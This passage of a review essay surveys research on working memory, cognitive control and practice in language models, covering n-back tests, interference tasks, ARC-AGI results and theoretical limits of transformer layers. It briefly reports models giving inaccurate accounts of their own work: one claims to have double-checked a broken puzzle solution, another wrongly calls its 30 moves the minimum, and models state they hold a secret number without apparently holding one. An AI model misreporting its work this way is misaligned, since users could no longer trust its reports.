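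Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models*, gave a similar test to seven OpenAI models, from the tiny text-ada-001 to GPT-4. On a 4 × 4 grid, people's average $d'$ was between 3.39 and 4.05, while the two smallest models scored between 0.01 and 2.51. GPT-4 could match or beat people at 1-back on the largest grid. Zhang and colleagues concluded that working memory helps explain why models struggle to reason. However, they showed the models each sequence all at once, so the test differed from the human one, and some of the small models weren't really doing the task. One wrote an endless row of dashes, and another copied the layout of the examples and began making up new questions.

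Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tested whether models had misread the task. They reused Gong and colleagues' letters but made each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, as in "f and e are different". A model that names the letter one place back during a 2-back task is doing 1-back instead.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
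|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, almost always did 1-back, whatever the instructions. Gemma 2 27B started a 2-back sequence correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back mistakes into Gemma's earlier answers, it made more of them. Inserting correct answers had much less effect. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 57% of the time at 10-back, and 72% when it had first seen worked examples of all the easier versions.

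This rules out a limit of three as a general fact about transformers. Qwen 1.5 14B's failure is evidence that it misunderstood the task and has little to do with memory of any kind. Gemma's drift supports the control view better, because the model had been doing the right task and lost track of it under the influence of its own mistakes, while *n* stayed the same. All of these models have since been superseded.

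### How attention spreads out in a small transformer

In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) looked for the cause of the decline. They mostly analyzed a transformer simple enough to inspect, with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. They trained 50 copies for each *n* on 800 sequences of 24 letters. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of *n* up to 6, the largest value they tried.

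At each position, attention gives every letter so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. What the model gets back is a blend of the letters in those proportions. At the start of training the weights were almost equal. As training went on, they gathered on the letter *n* places back, and accuracy rose with the weight on that letter. To measure how widely attention was spread over a whole sequence, Gong and Zhang used its total entropy:

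$$H_N = -\sum_{i=1}^{24}\sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The entropy is zero if every position puts all its weight on a single letter, and highest if every position spreads its weight evenly. As *n* increased, the entropy rose and accuracy fell.

This looks more like interference than a full store. A person doing 3-back has to hold three letters, but the transformer can look up any letter in the sequence, and it needs only one whether *n* is 1 or 6. A full store would have lost some letters, but here they are all still available, and the wrong ones make up too much of the blend. The other letters hardly matter when the right one gets 90% of the weight, but together they outweigh it when it gets only 40%. Attention was also more spread out late in the sequence, where there are more earlier letters to attend to.

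Gong and Zhang observed the attention weights but didn't change them, so the spread could be a symptom of poor learning rather than the cause of the errors. Most of the models with a second layer or extra heads scored above 95% for every *n* from 1 to 3. These models still got slightly worse as *n* increased, which Gong and Zhang take as evidence of an inherent limit in transformers. That seems too strong, particularly since they say the amount of training data might matter. But the experiment, like Sathe and colleagues', shows that a model can appear to have a capacity limit without forgetting anything.

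### Above-human spans and below-human control

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for the control view in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. They tested the memory and executive function (the control of thought and action) of six open models: a small and a large version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They wrote thirty versions of the prompts because small changes in wording can alter a model's score.

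| Test | Six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Card sorting, with human instructions | 12–32% | 77% |
| Flanker, with conflicting letters | about 40–60% | 93–96% |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for these models is executive function, not working memory. The span scores don't quite support ruling out working memory, since the models could copy the answers from the prompt. Those scores show that models make good use of a large context window, but the capacity view is about a different store. The low scores on the last two tests are more informative, though poor control isn't the only possible explanation for them.

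The card-sorting test uses cards that differ in the number, colour and shape of their symbols. The participant puts each card on a pile, finds out whether the choice was right, and has to work out the rule from this feedback. After 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. With the human instructions, the six models did no better than chance, which is about a third right for a model that picks one of the three rules at random for each card. Even with a strategy spelled out, the best model reached only 52%.

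This test is supposed to measure flexibility, and inflexible test-takers keep following an old rule after it has changed. Healthy adults did this on 12% of cards. The models did it on only 2% to 9%, because they rarely picked up a rule at all. In some models, accuracy rose slightly after a rule change and then dropped again, which fits the control view because it suggests that they found the rule and lost it. But a model that can't work out a rule from feedback would also score badly, however good its control.

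In the flanker test, the participant responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. The task is easy when all the letters call for the same response. People slow down when the letters conflict, as in BBCBB, but still get nearly everything right. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 94% on the easy strings to 47% on the conflicting ones. The model may have failed to ignore the outer letters or failed to find the middle one. Its accuracy on the easy strings doesn't show which, because any letter in them gives the right answer.

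A version of the same model with built-in reasoning got 91% of the conflicting strings right, though it typically wrote hundreds of tokens for each. Written reasoning can evidently make up for some failures of control. It helped much less with card sorting, where the reasoning often drifted off task, included cards that didn't exist, or didn't finish within 30,000 tokens. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do much better on both tests.

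Stronger models also struggle with the backward digit span. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports tests of 15 frontier models, which repeated digits almost perfectly in order, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to reverse them. The researchers attribute the difference to interference while a model manipulates the digits. Storage is an unlikely cause, because the list stays in the prompt and the model can use a new forward pass for every digit.

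Practice could also explain why models copy lists forwards better than backwards. When a model copies a list forwards, the last few digits it wrote match a stretch of the original, and transformers are very good at continuing a match like that. Copying backwards requires the model to match the digits in reverse order, which it rarely has to do in ordinary text.

Models with better backward spans also did better on Raven's matrices and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. This resembles the human correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence. However, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor behind 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, so almost any two tests should correlate, whether or not one ability depends on the other.

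### Interference from outdated values

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests whether a model can report the latest value of something that has been updated repeatedly. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, the latest value is 125. The model reads a mixed stream of updates to as many as 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and then has to give the latest value for each category. Psychologists call it proactive interference when old information disrupts memory for new information, and people who resist it well tend to have high working memory capacity.

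Wang and Sun tested models from 0.6 billion parameters up to the size of DeepSeek-V3, along with versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The tests used 46 categories, with 3 to 400 updates per category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. With few updates, the medium-sized and large models made no mistakes. At 400, accuracy had dropped to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models, while the large ones were still fairly accurate.

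The mistakes are good evidence for the control view. At first, models mostly gave values that had just been replaced. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back in the stream, and eventually many were values that had never appeared. Telling a model to forget the earlier updates barely helped. Human performance levels off after a certain amount of interference, and Wang and Sun suggest that people, unlike models, can break the link between a category and its old value.

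More updates also make the prompt longer, which could cause the decline even without interference. To rule this out, the researchers kept the stream the same length, with 46 categories and either 125 or 350 updates for each, and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when reporting two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% when reporting all 46. In a separate analysis of 30 open models, larger models resisted interference better, while context window length made no significant difference.

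Wang and Sun describe their finding as a capacity, a limited resource for resisting interference. They also made each value longer by running several words together, similar to tests showing that longer words reduce people's memory span. With ten words per value, every model's accuracy fell below 40%. This result is less persuasive, because a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. They tested models current in the first half of 2025, and left most of those with built-in reasoning out of the statistical analysis because those models took too long to answer.

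### Keeping a running total

In Wang and Sun's test, each new value replaces the old one. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could instead calculate each new value from the old one. In one example, Leo has 15 points, Carol gives him 2, and he then loses 2 and then 3. The model has to reply with only his final total, 12, in at most 16 tokens.

The 18 models got 84.9% of single sums right but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three updates to 0.8% with a hundred. When the models could write out their steps, they got 88.0% of the shorter problems right.

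Some of the lowest scores have nothing to do with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 short problems right because it hit the 16-token limit every time, but it got all 60 right when it could write out its steps. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise went from 14 to 60. Hou and colleagues therefore warn that a low score is not a fixed estimate of capacity. But GPT-5.2, which had no trouble with the format, got 56 of the 60 short problems right and only 21 of 140 longer ones. Newer models have since replaced all three.

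Poor control of information could explain some of the mistakes. When a model had to report someone's total after the second update, it sometimes gave the total after the first (47 times) or the last (19 times). It had apparently calculated a total correctly but reported it for the wrong update. These errors were a minority of the failures.

Hou and colleagues also ran a version in which the updates affected only other people, so the right answer was the person's original total. A model that couldn't ignore irrelevant updates should do badly here. Some smaller models did, and changed totals that should have stayed the same. But Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 right, compared with 4 of 60 when it had to apply the updates. It could pick out the right person and ignore the others, but it couldn't do the sum without writing anything down.

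Models also got about 90% right when an update replaced a colour, place or status. The answers are of a different kind, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that replacing a value a few times is much easier than adding to it. Wang and Sun's models began to fail only with far more updates. On short problems like Leo's, combining the numbers seems harder than discarding old ones.

### Holding something that was never written down

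None of these tests requires a model to remember anything that isn't in the text. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, criticise n-back studies for this reason and argue that models lack the internal buffer people use to hold information without stating it. In their simplest test, they ask a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a reply that it has thought of one, they ask, "Is the number you're thinking of 4?"

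They ask about each number 200 times, always in a new conversation. If the model really has a number in mind before it reads the question, and answers honestly, the chances of a "yes" to the ten questions should add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“is it } i\text{?”}) = 1$$

The choice doesn't have to be random. A model that always chooses 7 would answer yes to 7 every time and no to every other number, so its total would also be 1.

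For most of the 17 models the total was close to 0, because they answered no to every number. When a model answered yes, it was usually to 7. A few totals came close to 1, including 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but this seems to have been luck. When the same model had to think of a number from 1 to 3, its total was 2.18, so it must have answered yes to more than one number fairly often.

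Huang and colleagues also had two models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about how it compared with other objects in size, weight, length, density and hardness. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every game, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

Huang and colleagues blame the contradictions on the lack of a hidden state, but one of their control experiments suggests that this is only part of the problem. When they told GPT-4o what the object was at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the failures therefore remained even when the model didn't need to store anything internally. Poor comparisons, or interference from earlier questions, may matter more than the lack of a hidden state.

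The number test is better evidence, but it measures a specific ability, which is to choose a number, represent it while reading the conversation, and look it up when asked. Nothing in the architecture prevents this, since attention could find the number in the vectors from earlier positions even if no token names it. But learning to predict text may give a model little reason to settle on a number before anyone asks. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that training doesn't encourage it.

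This is compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' later finding that Claude can keep a concept active without writing it. When the model had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the instruction was in the prompt, so attention could keep returning to it. When it worked out "spider" to answer the question about legs, the concept had to last only part of one forward pass. A model can have both abilities and still fail to choose a secret number and stick to it.

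The models also differed, as Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and others of their generation. All have since been superseded, so the results don't show what newer models can do. But the results are enough to show that the output "I've thought of a number" is not evidence that a model holds one internally.

### Can control be separated from capacity?

Poor control reduces the capacity a system can use. If a store has eight places and irrelevant items take up half of them, it holds four useful items, the same as a store with four places and perfect control. A test that counts only the useful items held would give both stores the same score. Psychologists have the same problem when they test people, which is one reason they still disagree about the correlation between working memory and reasoning.

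A better test varies the number of relevant items and the amount of distraction separately. If limited capacity is the problem, a model should fail when it has too many relevant items, even without distractions. If control is the problem, it should fail with only one or two relevant items when there are enough distractions.

Wang and Sun's results don't neatly fit either a fixed number of storage places or a general inability to ignore old values. The larger models could report all 46 categories when each had only three updates, and Llama 4 Maverick could report two categories in a stream with thousands of outdated values. The combination of many categories and many updates caused the collapse.

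A model can look up each value in the text as it writes the answer, so these results don't show that it can hold 46 items internally. This also makes it odd that each answer becomes less accurate when the model has to report more categories. The model may use the list of categories at the start of the prompt to mark relevant updates as it reads, in which case a longer list would leave more marked values to confuse. Whether to call this a limit on capacity or on control is partly a matter of definition. Oberauer's idea of binding may describe it better than either, because the task requires a distinct link between each category and its latest value.

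The effect of model size doesn't show whether the limit is capacity or control of information. Larger models usually have wider residual streams, more attention heads and more layers, and have often had more training. Any of these could help them resist interference.

The two views make different predictions about Sinha and colleagues' word-and-number sums. To add seven numbers, a model has to find seven words in a list of a hundred. If the difficulty is selecting the right words, the sum should become much easier when the list contains only those seven. If the model can't hold enough values or do enough steps, removing the other 93 words should make little difference.

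Greenblatt's experiment with tables of facts is some evidence against the view that selecting the right information is the main problem, at least for fairly recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with the tables than without them, even though they contained many more entries than any one question needed.

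## The view that models are practised at language and less practised at new problems

According to the practice view, practice explains the whole gap between fluency and reasoning, as well as why models copy digits better forwards than backwards. In the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts vast amounts of text token by token, and every prediction is practice in producing plausible language. Far fewer predictions give it practice in reasoning without written steps, because people who publish the answer to a hard problem usually show their working. A model that can't total seven numbers at once may have had little practice at doing so. If so, a working-memory limit isn't needed to explain the failure.

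### Crystallized intelligence and borrowed templates

On this view, language models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence and much less fluid intelligence. Models reached human-level scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, while they were still mediocre at many other tasks, although some observers had expected a model with such a score to match people at most other things too. An SAT score is weaker evidence of how well a model would handle new material than it is for a teenager, because the teenager has seen only a limited number of practice papers and the model has read far more than any person could.

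On this view, a model that matches a person on familiar material will usually do much worse than that person on new material. This doesn't mean that models only repeat what they have read. Through practice, a model can also learn habits that help with problems it has never seen, such as checking an answer or trying things out in an unfamiliar situation. If the view is right, abilities should grow fastest where developers have the most training data. Steady improvement in many areas at once would count against it, and there has been a good deal of that as well.

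In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) makes a similar case from examples. In one, models had to slide six pieces around a three-by-three grid into a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that it had double-checked its solution, but pieces vanished and later reappeared in it. GPT-4.5 wrote that its 30 moves were the minimum, but an online solver needed 15. When Sotala instead began by asking Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

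Claude also made odd mistakes in fiction. It suggested that two federal agents pose as health and safety inspectors to get into parts of a hospital, when they could have used their own legal authority. Sotala argues that models fail to generalize, either applying a familiar pattern where it makes no sense or failing to use the right pattern even though they have it. Sotala connects this with Thane Ruthenis's idea of "templates", in which a model finds the closest familiar problem, fills in some details and solves that one. People can start from a template too, but they can also build a new mental model of the problem.

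Sotala adds that if later models succeed at these particular tasks, their success won't be evidence of general ability, because companies could easily train on them. That's fair, but it means that only tests on new tasks can settle the matter. The examples also don't isolate lack of practice as the cause. Pieces that vanish from a grid look at least as much like a failure to keep track of information, which the control view predicts.

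### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Researchers have long tested the practice view by changing a task that models do well. An influential early example is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023), which examined multi-digit multiplication. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites this work as evidence that transformers fail systematically on new combinations of operations they know. However, multiplication also involves many dependent steps and partial results to keep, so failing at it is consistent with the rival views too.

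Another classic test disguises a familiar problem. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from 2024, describes experiments in which models had to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. They did badly, and when the researchers renamed the objects and actions, even the largest models' scores fell to almost nothing. The steps and the number of blocks were the same, so neither serial depth nor capacity explains the fall. But the disguise was severe. In one version an object could "feast" another object, and in a second the names were random strings that would baffle most people. In a later update, the essay describes much better results from o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models with built-in reasoning, on both the plain and the disguised problems, and calls them significant evidence that language models can reason generally.

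Reasoning training didn't remove the problem from every model. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested small models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When problems included a rule that contradicted the facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models fell back on what they had memorised. But these problems require a model to suppress a known answer as well as use a new rule, so the result also fits the control view. A made-up rule that contradicted nothing would test novelty more directly.

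Larger and newer models still have trouble with some questions of this kind. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could work out the consequences of open-ended "what if" premises. All six were far from perfect, though they did better when the scenario was scientific or technical. Stronger models than these now exist.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

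Sharma and Chopra tried to vary familiarity while keeping the problem the same. They wrote 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to solve each problem in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands that act on a tape of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play's dialogue. All five languages can in principle express any algorithm that Python can, and the prompt included full documentation.

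| Language | Projects tagged on GitHub | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The best result in a rare language was nine problems solved out of 80, when the model could run its program and correct it up to five times. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

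This difference is very large, and the models could write up to 32,000 tokens per reply in every language. But the rare languages are also hard by design. Even a simple task can take a long Brainfuck program, and the programmer has to keep track of what is in each cell. These languages therefore probably demand more memory and more steps, as well as less familiar skills. The scores also don't follow rarity very closely. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, but no model solved any problems in it.

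In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six coding agents files, a shell and a way to run their programs. The agents adapted by metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce or manipulate other programs, so they could do much of the work in a language they already knew. This fits the practice view rather well, because the agents got around their lack of practice by turning a new problem into a familiar one.

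### How models do on problems designed to be new

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure how well models handle problems they have not practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also strongly states the practice view, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and there is an exact way to check their answers. It says that human reasoning, by contrast, isn't bound by knowledge of a field. This claim about people seems too strong, since experience makes even Raven's matrices easier for them.

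The foundation suspects that practice explains much of the recent success on its first two tests. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times over. Some evidence suggests that models have been trained on a lot of this material. The tests store colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt didn't give the colour code or mention ARC-AGI.

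ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, should be harder to prepare for. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs joined together. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them.

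When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored below 1%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's review of 160 attempts from the spring, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often learned an action's local effect correctly but misunderstood how it fit into the game as a whole. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. This is roughly what the practice view predicts, because near-mastery of one kind of puzzle carried over very little to another.

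Two later results make this explanation less convincing. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and had the software compact long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this help and 95.35% with it, although the researchers reran games with poor results at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

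The model's weights were the same in both cases, so it had the same practice in both. As with Sotala's sliding puzzle, the model had most of the ability it needed but didn't use it until someone organised the work differently. Much of the difficulty seems to have been in keeping and using what it had learned during the game. That is a memory problem in the everyday sense, but it concerns the text a model can go back to, not an internal workspace.

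Leading models now do very well on these games. The table's figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The highest scores come from setups that also keep the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, highest score |
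|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it didn't get its score by trying everything. The ability also doesn't depend on a company's private software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, whose agents try short runs of actions and record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, though nobody had trained its weights on the test games.

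These results refute the strong claim that models can solve only problems close to those in their training. A defender of the practice view could suggest that developers trained models on similar games after March, which would explain part of the rise without any new general ability. A defender could also argue that models have now practised working out unfamiliar games. But a practised skill at solving new problems is close to what psychologists mean by fluid intelligence, so accepting this defence means giving up much of the original distinction.

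It's also unclear how far the skill extends beyond games with fixed rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the result is impressive but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and expects it to work best where answers can be checked. Models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can also perform very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% and 2.55%. The setups may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

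### What training on reasoning problems shows

The best argument for the practice view is that training on reasoning problems improved models a lot without an obvious change in their architecture. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same number of layers and the same residual stream width, but R1, after its extra training, could count far longer lists of words. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, long after OpenAI's o1 and o3 had made their breakthrough on it. If the limit had been the size of an internal store fixed by the architecture, more training shouldn't have helped this much.

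But reasoning training also taught models to write much longer reasoning. R1 can write down each subtotal, so it differs from V3 in how much it has practised, how many serial steps it can take and how much it has to hold internally. Any of these differences could explain the improvement. A defender of the capacity view can also argue that training might enlarge the usable part of an internal store even when the architecture stays the same.

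To isolate the effect of practice, researchers could train one copy of a model to answer a particular kind of problem immediately, and give a second copy the same amount of training on something unrelated. They would then use Ariel and colleagues' method to force both copies to answer immediately. The test should include both the practised kind of problem and an unpractised kind with the same number of values and dependent steps. If the first copy did much better than the second on the practised kind but no better on the unpractised kind, practice would be the best explanation.

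Some existing experiments come close to testing this view. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the steps, but could not do the same with two invented facts. Real facts appear in many texts and contexts, so this result favours the practice view, although where the network stores a fact could also matter.

Greenblatt's direct-answer tests also control for written reasoning, by allowing none, and Gemini 3 Pro did far better on them than GPT-4. Silent reasoning has therefore improved a lot, for reasons other than longer written answers. But the models differ in far more than practice. For example, Google hasn't said how many layers Gemini 3 Pro has, so extra depth could account for some of the improvement.

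GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings provide little evidence about silent reasoning. When it could keep its earlier work, it scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the setting at "none" and 98.6% at the maximum. But at "none" the model could still write notes between moves, and that run cost more, about $23,500 against $17,300, so it wasn't answering with little computation. In the standard setup, it oddly scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%).

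### How practice can free working memory

Practice and capacity may not be separate explanations. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider published experiments in which people held a few characters in memory and looked for them in a rapid series of displays. In one condition, targets never appeared as distractors, and after much practice people became almost as fast and accurate with several targets as with one. In the other condition, a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, and extra items continued to slow people down however long they practised.

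Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that consistent practice makes a task automatic, so that it no longer uses much of a person's limited capacity. But when they swapped the targets and distractors, people at first did worse than they had as beginners and needed thousands of trials to recover. The small models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* had a similar problem when a new rule contradicted what they had learned.

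If models work the same way, a small workspace could limit them only on tasks they haven't practised enough. A model would then write fluently without needing the workspace, but struggle with new problems that do need it. Claude provides some support for this, since it still wrote fluent Spanish after "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in its J-space. But practice evidently doesn't make every familiar task independent of the workspace, because removing the J-space still impairs translation, which models have also practised a lot.

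The more a task requires a model to hold in working memory, the more practice the model could also need to learn it. Sathe and colleagues' small transformer, for example, was harder to train when it had to track more symbols. On this account, capacity and practice together explain the gap between fluency and reasoning, and neither is the sole limit.

The two explanations still lead to different predictions about training. If practice makes a task automatic, each additional item should add less difficulty as training continues, and the intermediate results should gradually disappear from the J-space. If a fixed capacity is the limit, the model should improve on problems up to a certain number of items but not beyond it, however many examples it sees. The experiments on Claude can't distinguish the two because they compared different tasks in models that had already finished training.

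## Experiments that separate storage from serial steps

Hard problems usually require both more storage for intermediate results and more successive steps, so a model's failures on them can't show whether the capacity view or the serial-depth view is right. A useful experiment has to vary either the storage or the number of steps and keep the other fixed, in the problem or in the model.

### A two-by-two test

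The box puzzle makes a good test if several people follow notes at the same time. Suppose the boxes have numbers instead of letters:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note inside | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Each person starts at a different box and follows the same number of notes. The model has to add up the numbers of the boxes where they finish, without writing anything before the total. Someone who starts at box 1 and follows four notes goes to boxes 4, 6, 8 and 5, which adds 5 to the total.

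| | One note each | Four notes each |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, starting at 1 and 2 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Five people, starting at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 | 4 + 7 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 19 | 5 + 4 + 8 + 1 + 3 = 21 |

With more people, the model has more results to keep separate until it adds them. More notes require more lookups in a row but don't change the number of results.

The capacity view predicts that accuracy will fall mainly from the top row to the bottom row, and the serial-depth view predicts that it will fall mainly from left to right. The control view predicts that the length of the list will matter more than row or column, because the model must ignore every extra box. The practice view predicts that a model will do best on whichever version it was trained on, and that this training will help little with the others.

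A real test would need longer lists and many values of both numbers. It would also need a control in which the model adds five numbers it can read in the prompt, because adding five numbers is harder than adding two even with nothing to look up.

A model that fails on a long chain might have enough layers but too little storage for the doubling shortcut, so long chains may still not separate storage from serial steps. Short chains are a safer test because a model with dozens of layers can follow four notes one at a time.

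Existing results fill in parts of this table, though with different materials. Sinha and colleagues' word-and-number sums resemble the bottom-left cell, and models failed when there were about seven values to add. Greenblatt's factual questions moved from the left column to the right when the model had to name the element whose atomic number equaled a sum, and accuracy fell sharply. Moving down and moving right both seem to lower accuracy, so experiments that change the resources available to the model are more informative.

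### How much one layer can carry

Mathematicians have proved a limit on storage too, but it depends on a lack of steps. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then lists every mother's profession, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The answer combines two functions. One gives John's mother, Helen, and the other gives Helen's profession. They proved that a single transformer layer can't answer such questions reliably if

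$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in each list, $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ is how many numbers each head returns, and $p$ is the number of bits in each of those numbers.

The left side is how much information attention can bring from the list of professions to the position where the model answers. Each head returns a weighted average, so the whole list contributes only one vector of $d$ numbers and one number for its total weight. The right side is the number of bits needed to write out the whole list, because $n$ inputs can be matched with $n$ outputs in $n^n$ ways.

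The layer would need the whole list because all its lookups happen at once. While one head retrieves the fact that John's mother is Helen, the others are already reading the list of professions, so they can't use that fact to select Helen's. If they can't copy the whole list to the answer's position, some pairs of different lists will produce the same result there, and the model will answer incorrectly for one of them.

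Kurtulush gives the figures for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. The left side is 28 × 129 × 16 = 57,792 bits, and the right side exceeds it when the lists have more than about 4,700 entries. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate, $R/(3n\log_2 n)$, where $R$ is the shortfall in bits. With random lists of 10,000 entries, one such layer would get at least 18% of questions wrong.

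Doubling the number of heads would raise the threshold to about 8,800 entries. But a second layer removes the need to carry the list at all, since the model can find Helen in the first layer and look up her profession in the second. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result breaks down for multiple layers. (*Limits of Deep Learning*, from the same year, proves a similar limit for one-layer state-space models, an alternative to transformers, so the problem isn't peculiar to attention.)

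Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the idea to any fixed number of layers. Their theorem says that $L$ layers can't apply $L$ functions in sequence when

$$Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. With one more layer, the task becomes easy for a model whose size grows only very slowly with the prompt. Without that layer, the model's width has to grow as a power of the prompt's length. One extra layer can therefore do the work of an enormous amount of extra width, at least on tasks of this kind.

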